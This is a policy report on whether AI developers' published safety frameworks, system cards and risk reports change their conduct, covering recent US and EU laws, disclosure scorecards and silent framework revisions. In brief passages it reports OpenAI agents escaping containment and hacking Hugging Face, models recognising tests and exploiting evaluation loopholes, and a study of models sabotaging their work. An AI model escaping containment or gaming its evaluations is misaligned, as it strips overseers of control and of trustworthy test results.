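# Telling Whether Published AI Safety Documentation Changes What Developers Do

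## The documents and three questions to ask of them

AI safety documentation consists of the texts in which AI developers describe the risks of their models and what they do about them. It grew out of the model card, a short standard form that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 for reporting what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs. Since 2023, the developers of the most capable models have added longer documents about severe dangers, such as models helping people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Developers wrote the first of these voluntarily, but California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to some of them, and New York will do so on 1 January 2027.

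Those duties rest on the expectation that a company will behave differently if it writes down its safety practices and shows them to others. That may be true, but companies may also mostly write down what they were going to do anyway, or the text may have little to do with their daily work.

### Four kinds of document

Developers publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a particular model to report its tests, known risks and safeguards. OpenAI published an early one with GPT-4 in March 2023. It described how more than 50 outside experts had probed the model for dangerous behaviour before release.

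A safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for, sets capability thresholds (levels of ability at which extra safeguards become necessary) and states what it will do when a model reaches one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, summarises the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. That version covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to improve itself. A model that reaches the "High" level needs security controls and safeguards. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI is to halt further development until its controls meet a stricter standard. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025.

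A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the overall risk from its models and safeguards together. In 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on the danger that its models might sabotage the work they were doing, and judged the risk of a resulting catastrophe very low but not negligible.

A risk register is a list of identified risks, each with an owner, a rating and a planned response. Organisations commonly use them but usually keep them private. The British government, however, publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment, with ratings for the likelihood and impact of events such as pandemics and floods. Outsiders may be able to see an AI developer's rule for keeping such records but not the records themselves. Under NVIDIA's framework, for instance, engineering teams must document the test results and mitigation measures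 for a model with a medium risk score and review them periodically, but those files stay in the company.

Developers therefore publish system cards, frameworks and risk reports, sometimes with passages blacked out, and keep the registers private. The private records are often the ones that would show whether the published ones are true.

### What the law now attaches to them

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, made the previously voluntary safety framework compulsory. AGORA archives the full text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The heaviest duties fall on companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework covering ten topics, including how it sets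 its thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risk from using its models internally. The statute leaves the content to the company and doesn't set those thresholds or prescribe any tests.

The company must review its framework at least yearly. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, which it may put in a system card. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A company that breaks any of these rules, including by failing to follow its own framework, can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can sue for.

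Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to a California Legislature analysis, their amendments included cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million, adding the good-faith exemption, limiting some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and taking risk assessments of internally used models out of public view. Developers now send summaries of those assessments confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The narrower definition of an incident has already had consequences. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state took the position that the event fell below the law's reporting threshold.

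New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. According to a comparison by the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, has the same duty to publish and obey a framework and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, where California gives 15 days, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also sets up an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. But the act doesn't protect whistleblowers, and it penalizes developers for misleading the public about their compliance with their frameworks but not about the catastrophic risk from their models.

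The California and New York laws share a theory of why they should help. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), describes it as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while giving public bodies the power to check. Legislators in both states were fairly modest about the result. They stated an intent "to create more transparency" in both California's law and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and added that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care.

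The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 2025 gives developers one way to meet them. According to Bengio and colleagues, the Code's provisions for the most advanced models cover evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, information security and the reporting of serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. A signatory with a model in the most advanced class must write a safety and security framework and send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office. The public gets only summaries, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk. The fines are much larger than the American ones, at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

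On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal safety controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. No statute backs the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the first deadlines, which the companies agreed in December: an auditor by the end of 2026 and minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing.

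### Accuracy, adherence and effect

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to spend ten working days testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it. An outsider can ask whether the system card gives the true number of days spent testing (accuracy), whether the developer spent the ten days it promised (adherence), and how many days it would have spent if it had never written the framework (effect).

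The questions of accuracy, adherence and effect can have different answers. A developer that tests for seven days after committing to more, and reports seven, is accurate but has not adhered. If it reports ten, its report is inaccurate too. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance and separately penalises failure to comply. It has no rule about effect, and could hardly have one, because a document may have no effect when the developer was already careful, and no court would fine a company for that.

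The effect is a difference between two quantities:

Effect = C₁ − C₀

Here C₁ is the developer's conduct with the document in place and C₀ is its conduct in the same circumstances without it. An investigator with access can observe C₁, but C₀ is counterfactual, so investigators have to estimate it from evidence such as the developer's own past, another developer, or testimony about how people inside the company made a decision. A sufficiently good audit could establish adherence, because that only requires comparing C₁ with the promise.

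The table uses the ten-day promise, with invented numbers, to show how adherence and effect combine.

| | The document changed conduct | The document changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer kept its promise** | Tests for 10 days; would have tested for 4. Effect: +6 days | Tests for 10 days; would have tested for 10. Effect: 0 |
| **The developer broke its promise** | Tests for 7 days; would have tested for 4. Effect: +3 days | Tests for 4 days; would have tested for 4. Effect: 0 |

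A high rate of kept promises is weak evidence that the promises matter. An auditor who looked only at adherence would pass the developer that promised what it already did and fail the one that promised ten days of testing and managed seven, even though only the second developer's promise led to more testing, by three days. The broken promise could still have done harm, since people outside the company may have relied on the full ten days.

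Developers sometimes promise to do what they already do. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the White House steps in some form, or had previously committed to them. The companies could honour those parts of the accord without changing anything. California's legislators made a similar point in SB 53. Their findings, in the AGORA copy, state that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. If that is right, the law probably had little effect in its first year on whether the leading companies publish a framework at all. An effect would be more likely to appear in how detailed the frameworks are, or among developers that had lagged behind.

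A document can still have an effect when conduct does not change. Suppose that a developer tested for ten days both before and after it published its framework, but that without the framework, a race with a rival would have cut testing to six days. The framework's effect is then four days of testing, although a chart of testing time would be flat. This matters for AI in particular, because companies in a fast race have strong reasons to cut corners, and a commitment may work by keeping an existing practice in place.

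Publishing a commitment can also make a developer less careful. A developer that would have tested for fifteen days might treat the published ten as sufficient and stop there, and it would still have kept its promise.

The phrase "without the document" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the developer never worked out a policy, that it had the same policy as an internal memo, or that it published the policy but faced no penalty for ignoring it. Each comparison has its own answer. Evidence that a framework helped engineers plan does not show that publishing it mattered, let alone that a law requiring publication did.

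### Decoupling

Sociologists were studying the gap between stated policy and daily practice long before AI companies existed. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often adopt formal rules and structures because outsiders expect them of a proper organisation, whether or not they help with the work. A bus company, for example, must run its required routes even when few passengers use them. An organisation that followed every such rule would hinder its own work, and one that openly dropped them would lose its good standing. So it keeps the rules on paper and lets the work go on more or less as before. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts because inspection is light and people inside and outside the organisation assume good faith.

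According to the theory, a company is most likely not to follow its safety framework when outsiders reward it for having one, following it is burdensome, and nobody outside can see what the company does. All three conditions held for AI developers when the first frameworks appeared. This does not prove that developers failed to follow them, but it means an outsider can infer rather little about practice from the existence of a framework, even a detailed one.

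In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two gaps. The first, which Meyer and Rowan had described, is between policy and practice. The second is between means and ends. Here the organisation carries out the policy by hiring the staff, filling in the forms and holding the reviews, but this activity has little connection with the purpose it is meant to serve. Bromley and Powell thought the second gap was becoming more common because outside demands for accountability make it harder to adopt a policy without carrying it out. Monitors can check whether a review took place much more easily than whether it did any good.

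The means–ends gap is a practical worry for AI. A developer could run every test in its framework on time and report the results honestly. Its accuracy and adherence would be perfect, and the framework's effect may be large if the developer would otherwise have run fewer tests. But the tests protect people only if they can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks does not address this problem. If Bromley and Powell are right, such penalties might shift some companies from ignoring their policies to carrying out policies that do not work.

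An effect, as defined above, is therefore a change in what developers do. Measuring that change well does not settle whether it makes anyone safer.

### How a document could change conduct

A framework can set an internal deadline by requiring a safeguard once a model reaches a threshold. A team that expects a model to reach the threshold has a reason to build the safeguard beforehand, and staff who want more time or money for safety can cite the framework. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early-warning alerts, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic has claimed outright that its framework forced it to build safeguards. But a company with the same worries and no framework might have taken the same precautions, and a private policy can set deadlines too, so this effect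 does not depend on publication.

Outside pressure does depend on publication, because a published commitment gives journalists, customers, investors and employees something definite to compare with the company's behaviour. SB 53 helps employees apply this pressure by protecting certain safety staff who report violations and requiring the largest developers to run an anonymous channel for such reports. Pressure works only if somebody can notice a breach, so readers can exert the least pressure on the commitments that are hardest to check from outside, such as those on internal security or internal use.

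Legal exposure gives the company's lawyers an interest in the text. A promise that the Attorney General can enforce is more expensive to break, and at least one watchdog group has already alleged a breach of SB 53. The penalty may be too small to deter developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the framework duty covers, though violations can add up and a public lawsuit has costs of its own. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer is also liable for departing from a framework that it wrote itself, which gives it a reason to make few definite promises. Legal exposure could therefore increase adherence to the frameworks while reducing their effect on what developers do.

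Lastly, rivals may imitate a developer's framework. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish their own. Imitation could explain this sequence, but so could government pressure around the summits. The resulting frameworks cover similar risks with quite different tiers and safeguards, which suggests that the form of the document spread more easily than the practice. Imitation would also make a framework's effect harder to measure. One way to estimate what a developer would have done without its framework is to look at a developer that has none, but that fails if the second company changed its behaviour because of the first.

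All of these pressures arrive together. The companies' deadline for hiring auditors under the White House accord is 31 December 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect the next day. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced an investigation of AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic one day after the accord. If a developer tests its models more thoroughly in the spring of 2027, the timing alone will not show which of these pressures caused the change, or whether a frightening incident did.

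### The current verdict

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the "effectiveness of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks is uncertain" for several reasons. Few outsiders have assessed whether developers comply, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there are no standardised external audits. The frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk used in aviation and nuclear power, and do not fully match international standards for risk management. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study which found that earlier voluntary commitments were fulfilled unevenly, and infer that adherence will vary between companies and subjects.

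Most of this concerns adherence, and a little concerns the quality of the promises. Bengio and colleagues do not estimate effect in the sense of C₁ − C₀, but they list as open questions how far companies meet their voluntary commitments, what stops them from doing so fully, and how they fit the frameworks into the rest of their risk management. So when they published in February 2026, researchers did not yet know how often developers kept their promises, let alone what developers would have done without them. Bengio and colleagues also judged it too early to assess in detail how the new legal requirements, including SB 53, would affect risk management or actual outcomes.

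## Scoring what developers disclose

The most common way to check on AI developers from outside is to score what they publish against a rubric, a fixed list of criteria with rules for awarding points. Researchers need no access to the company and can apply the same rubric to a dozen developers at once. They have surveyed the model cards on Hugging Face in much the same way. These methods directly measure what developers disclose, and it is difficult to infer from that what developers do.

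### From a promise to a score

A published promise is usually too broad to mark as kept or broken. In 2023, for example, AI companies promised the White House that they would work on "protecting children". Researchers so split each promise into indicators, which are narrower questions that a reader can answer from documents. Some indicators are yes/no, such as whether the company pays outsiders who find flaws in its AI systems. Others are graded, for example from 0 to 100% according to how fully a document covers a practice. Yes/no indicators are easier to score consistently, but a token effort can get the same score as a thorough one.

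The researchers then fix a cut-off date, decide which sources count, search them for evidence on each indicator and record the passage behind each score. Ideally two people code everything independently. Their agreement rate is the share of scores on which they matched before discussing them. Some of those matches are luck, which Cohen's kappa corrects for:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement two coders would reach if they assigned points at random at their usual rates. Kappa is 1 when the coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. The coders settle their differences by discussion. The company's score is the average over the indicators, sometimes weighted by importance.

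High agreement means that the criteria are clear. It doesn't mean that the documents are true, since both coders read the same ones.

### The White House commitments of 2023

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied this method to eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 16 companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous behaviour, to report publicly on what the models can and cannot do, and to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

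Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 yes/no indicators directly from the commitments, with two to seven per commitment. They counted only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two of them each scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. Coders who awarded points at random at the study's overall rate would have agreed about half the time, so kappa would be roughly 0.51, which is moderate. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

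OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3%. The published conference paper gives the average score as 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract, while the abstract on the journal's web page gives 52%. The best figure to use is 53.3% because it agrees with the paper's averages for subgroups of companies.

The security of model weights had the lowest average score, 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The results section also gives 22.9%, but this can't be right because the other five companies scored at most two thirds each, which makes the average at most 20.8%.) A zero means that the search found no sufficient document, not that the company leaves its weights unguarded. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may keep quiet about its security for security reasons.

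Some of the points are also less impressive than they look. Eight companies received full credit on the four indicators about marking AI-generated audio and images because they make no audio or image models. Without those 32 points, the average would fall from 53.3% to 50%. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit a constructive step even when the company also did something that undermined it.

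The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect which companies chose to sign early. The study has no comparable scores from before July 2023, so it cannot rule out that the commitments changed the first group's behavior more. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish reports showing, among other things, whether they acted differently from how they would have acted without the commitment.

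### Three other scorecards

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the promises in 12 safety frameworks by comparing them with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their rubric has 65 weighted criteria, each graded in seven steps from 0 to 100%. On risk tolerance, for instance, they looked for a clear statement of the most risk the company will accept, such as a number of deaths for biological risks. A firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

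The scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best provision found in any of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would reach 54%, so most developers could promise much more by using provisions that others have already written. Stelling and colleagues say they take the documents at face value, so the scores may underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less. The scores also reflect whether a provision is present, not how good it is, so a capability threshold earns credit even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model.

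This score measures how definite a company's promises are, which matters because nobody can check whether it has kept a vague one. A company can also write its framework to score well. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, write its framework, which came third with 24%, ahead of Meta's and Google DeepMind's.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, not on what they promise. It applied 100 yes/no indicators to each company's flagship model, covering the data and computing power used to build it, the model itself, and how people use it. Seven companies filled in their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators per company and missed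 what the humans found on eight. The two coders agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 scores, for a kappa of about 0.78, calculated as before. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, and its sharp fall in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the criteria and the set of companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, a summary from the university's institute for human-centred AI, puts the fall in its title but also mentions the new criteria. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators as they were, added 55 new ones and reworked the rest. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically optimised for. Only seven companies submitted reports in 2025,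 down from 14.

To separate these causes, researchers can score the new documents on the old rubric as well:

Change in average = effect of the new rubric + change in disclosure

The 17-point fall combines the effect of the new rubric with a change in what developers disclosed. Researchers can measure the first by scoring the 2025 documents on both rubrics, and the second by scoring the 2024 and 2025 documents on the old rubric. With only nine shared indicators, it is hard to say how large each effect is. Some of the fall comes from reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

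The rise in 2024 had a similar problem. Wan and colleagues explain that in 2023 the researchers used only public information, whereas in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which could contain new information. This change accounted for much of the rise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert judgement instead of point-by-point coding. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The index gives OpenAI a C in its table but a C+ in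 its text. A C+ starts at 2.3, so a difference of 0.02 points determines whether OpenAI's grade fell since the previous edition.

Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition, so comparing the two editions is much safer than with the transparency index, though the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The experts' reasons included its conduct, such as reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. But xAI also declined to answer the institute's survey for the first time, and answering the survey is one of the indicators.

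The institute does use evidence that companies don't control, such as benchmark results, journalism and lawsuits. But it concedes that it relies mainly on public information, has to assume official reports are truthful, and finds poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. The title of its announcement of the previous edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), is stronger than such evidence can easily support.

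### A higher score without any change in conduct

Suppose a rubric has 30 indicators, and a firm carries out 24 of the practices but publishes evidence for only 15. It scores 50%. The following year it carries out the same 24 practices, publishes evidence for all of them, and scores 80%. A reader would wrongly conclude that the firm had become much safer.

If everything that the firm publishes is true, the score is the product of two shares:

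Score = share of practices carried out × share of those that the firm discloses

In the first year, the firm scores 24/30 × 15/24 = 50%. A rival that carries out only 15 of the practices and discloses all of them also scores 50%. From that score, an outsider can tell only that a firm carries out at least 15 of the practices and perhaps all 30. The score can also rise when a firm becomes less careful. If the firm had dropped four practices and disclosed the remaining 20, its score would have risen from 50% to 67%. If some disclosures are false, a firm may carry out fewer practices than its score implies.

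Something like the first part of this example does happen. In the 2024 edition of the transparency index, companies each published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent each company its provisional scores, and the replies raised the average score by nearly ten points, mostly within about two months. The companies had looked up the answers and agreed to release them, and they can hardly have changed how they build their models in that time.

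Wang and colleagues found that, at the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments had not published sufficient information about how they protect their model weights. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 companies disclosed such measures. The two studies covered different sets of companies, and the index used one indicator on the subject where Wang and colleagues used three. But Wan and colleagues also attribute the better result to their index, which they say led some companies to make new disclosures. This is one of the few effects that anybody has traced to a published scorecard, but it is an effect on what companies say about their security, and it leaves open whether the weights are now harder to steal.

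### When disclosure was part of the promise

The invented firm partly deserved its 50%, because it had promised to be open and was not. Seven of the 30 indicators come from the sixth White House commitment, which required companies to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. For those seven, a missing document is a broken promise, so the score measures adherence directly.

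The reply does not cover the other 23. A company that promised to guard against insider threats did not promise to describe how it does so. Wang and colleagues point out that companies may keep these commitments without giving the public any evidence. They still think it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the commitments were high-profile and public and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that most companies could reveal more without harming their security or finances. For every indicator on the security of model weights, at least one company had already done so. These are good reasons to want more disclosure, but they do not make a company's silence evidence that it does nothing.

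In the invented example, it matters which nine practices the firm left out. If it had published everything the sixth commitment covers and was silent only on internal matters, it broke no promise to disclose. A more informative scorecard would report two numbers, one for the indicators where developers promised publication and one for the rest.

The law is requiring developers to disclose more items. Under SB 53, a large developer breaks the law if it publishes no framework or omits any of the ten required topics, whatever it does in private. The law doesn't require disclosure of every detail, and it applies only to developers above its thresholds.

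### What a missing document means

New York City's Local Law 144 shows the trouble such a threshold can cause. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues looked for these audit summaries and notices and found them at only a small minority of employers.

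The law covers only tools that carry substantial weight in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that has posted nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might be ignoring the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing document doesn't show that the employer failed to comply.

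Officials with legal powers did not do much better. When the New York State Comptroller later audited the city's enforcement, the auditors looked at the same companies as the city department in charge and flagged far more possible violations than the department had. Those violations could not be confirmed without knowing what tools each company used.

Whether SB 53 requires an AI developer to publish a framework depends partly on how much computing power the developer has used to train a model. Of the 13 companies in the 2025 transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power went into their final training run. The largest developers are clearly covered, but if a mid-sized developer has no framework on its website, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the law required it to publish one.

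Experts can also interpret the same lack of disclosure in opposite ways. When the Future of Life Institute asked its panel to grade how companies treat whistleblowers, there was little evidence for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some of the experts found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. The institute also cautions that Chinese companies may publish few voluntary commitments partly because they deal with their regulators through other channels.

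A rubric can reduce this ambiguity by rewarding a company for explaining a gap. Wan and colleagues now award the point if a developer states that it lacks the information and names the party that holds it, such as a cloud provider that knows the energy use of a training run. A law could similarly require a developer without a framework to declare why it doesn't need one. A regulator could then investigate a false declaration.

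### How much depends on the rubric

The table sets the four scorecards side by side.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What they score** | Evidence that companies kept eight promises | The content of safety frameworks | Openness about a flagship model | Safety practice in general |
| **Companies** | 16 | 12 | 13 | 9 |
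| **Indicators** | 30, yes/no | 65, graded and weighted | 100, yes/no | 37, weighed freely by experts |
| **Main evidence** | Companies' own publications | Frameworks only | Companies' reports and publications | Public information, benchmarks, a survey |
| **Highest** | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% | IBM, 95 | Anthropic, C+ |
| **Lowest** | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Mistral, F |

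A company can score very well in one study of disclosure and badly in another. OpenAI scored highest on the White House commitments, where IBM scored 53%. In the transparency index, IBM scored 95, while OpenAI was in a middle group that averaged 36. The two studies covered different things. Differing outlooks between research groups are an unlikely explanation, because Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both.

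Investors have faced this problem for longer. Several agencies rate companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, and they often rate the same company quite differently. In *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon traced the disagreement to three sources. Agencies may differ in scope, as when one rates lobbying and another ignores it. They may differ in measurement, as when both rate labour practices but one looks at staff turnover and the other at lawsuits. Or they may weight the same items differently. Measurement contributed the most to the disagreement and weighting the least, so giving all the raters the same weights would have reduced it very little.

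Berg and colleagues also found signs that a rating agency's general opinion of a company influenced its scores on particular topics. The Future of Life Institute's method is more open to this bias than the others because its experts grade whole areas at their own discretion. Yes/no coding against a quoted passage is less open to it.

The AI scorecards differ in scope and measurement too. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the Future of Life Institute's latest grades are a D+ for Meta and a C for Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, another rating project, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework contains more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. The other raters also count factors such as safety research and model cards. SaferAI's 2024 rubric covered all of a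 company's public documents, but Stelling and colleagues limited the newer version to the framework, partly to stop companies from gaining an advantage by publishing more.

An investigator can therefore learn little from a developer's total score about whether it keeps a particular promise. The individual scores are more useful. Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues both publish a justification for each score, so a reader can see which document supports it, decide whether that document is good evidence of the practice, and look for evidence that the company did not write.

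## Tracking how published promises are rewritten

To judge whether a developer kept a promise, an auditor needs to know what the developer had promised at the time. If a developer commits to ten days of testing, tests for only seven, and then edits its framework to require seven, an auditor who reads only the current version will wrongly conclude that the developer kept its promise.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) documents many revisions that make this kind of check harder. In December 2025, for example, xAI wrote in its framework that its models should be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK, a limit that outsiders could test. The June 2026 version replaced that number with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each risk. Zhu found no public explanation from xAI. SB 53 already required developers to justify material changes by then, but it doesn't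 define "material", and Zhu does not accuse the company of a breach.

The EU's Code of Practice has more detailed rules on revision. A signatory must assess its framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog of how and why the framework changed. The signatory doesn't have to publish the changelog, and neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a developer to list every commitment it has changed.

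### From archived versions to coded changes

Developers often overwrite an old framework with the new one, so researchers have to recover earlier texts from the developers' own version histories and the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages. Zhu gathered 43 framework files from 12 developers, along with nine related documents. In nine cases a developer had replaced a file without giving the replacement a new version number. Most of these edits fixed spelling or formatting, but in one, in March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from its statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones.

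Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, used software to find the changes across 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies. The program paired each old sentence with the most similar new one, and the researchers sorted the resulting 3,463 edits by topic. This method shows where a text changed, but it is a poor guide to whether a promise became weaker, because changing "will" to "may" leaves a sentence almost identical. Stelling and colleagues found such changes in xAI's framework. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so.

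Zhu therefore traced commitments instead of sentences. A commitment is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, however weakly. Zhu compared each version with the next and coded each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to a less binding place, or added. Zhu counted only material changes, those that altered a commitment's scope, threshold, or strength, who carries it out, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" was material, but dropping one from a list of examples was not.

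Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and sorted it into one of three groups:

- **Announced.** Meta wrote in its changelog that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations."
- **Partly announced.** Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to every twelve. In its changelog it mentioned "adjusting" the schedule but not in which direction.
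- **Silent.** OpenAI had committed to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. In the next version it kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a reader could not identify from the developer's account. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

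Strict rate = (P + S) / M

Lenient rate = S / M

Here M is the number of material changes, P is the number the developer partly announced, and S is the number it made silently. Under the strict rate, a vague mention counts as silence. Between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, Zhu found 86 material changes, of which Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and made 27 silently. The strict rate is (31 + 27) / 86 = 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86 = 31%.

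### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, was the policy's largest revision. In version 2.2, Anthropic had said it would pause training if a model became capable enough to need stronger security before that security was in place. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains narrower promises to delay. One applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. Another applies when all the competitors at that level can make a strong case that their own models are safe.

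*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, lists other changes. Anthropic turned protection against the theft of model weights by state-backed hackers into a recommendation to the whole industry. It dropped its threshold for a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, along with the promise to explain at that point how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks without explaining why in the policy. But it added the regular risk reports, a public roadmap of non-binding safety goals, and a promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if they cost about the same.

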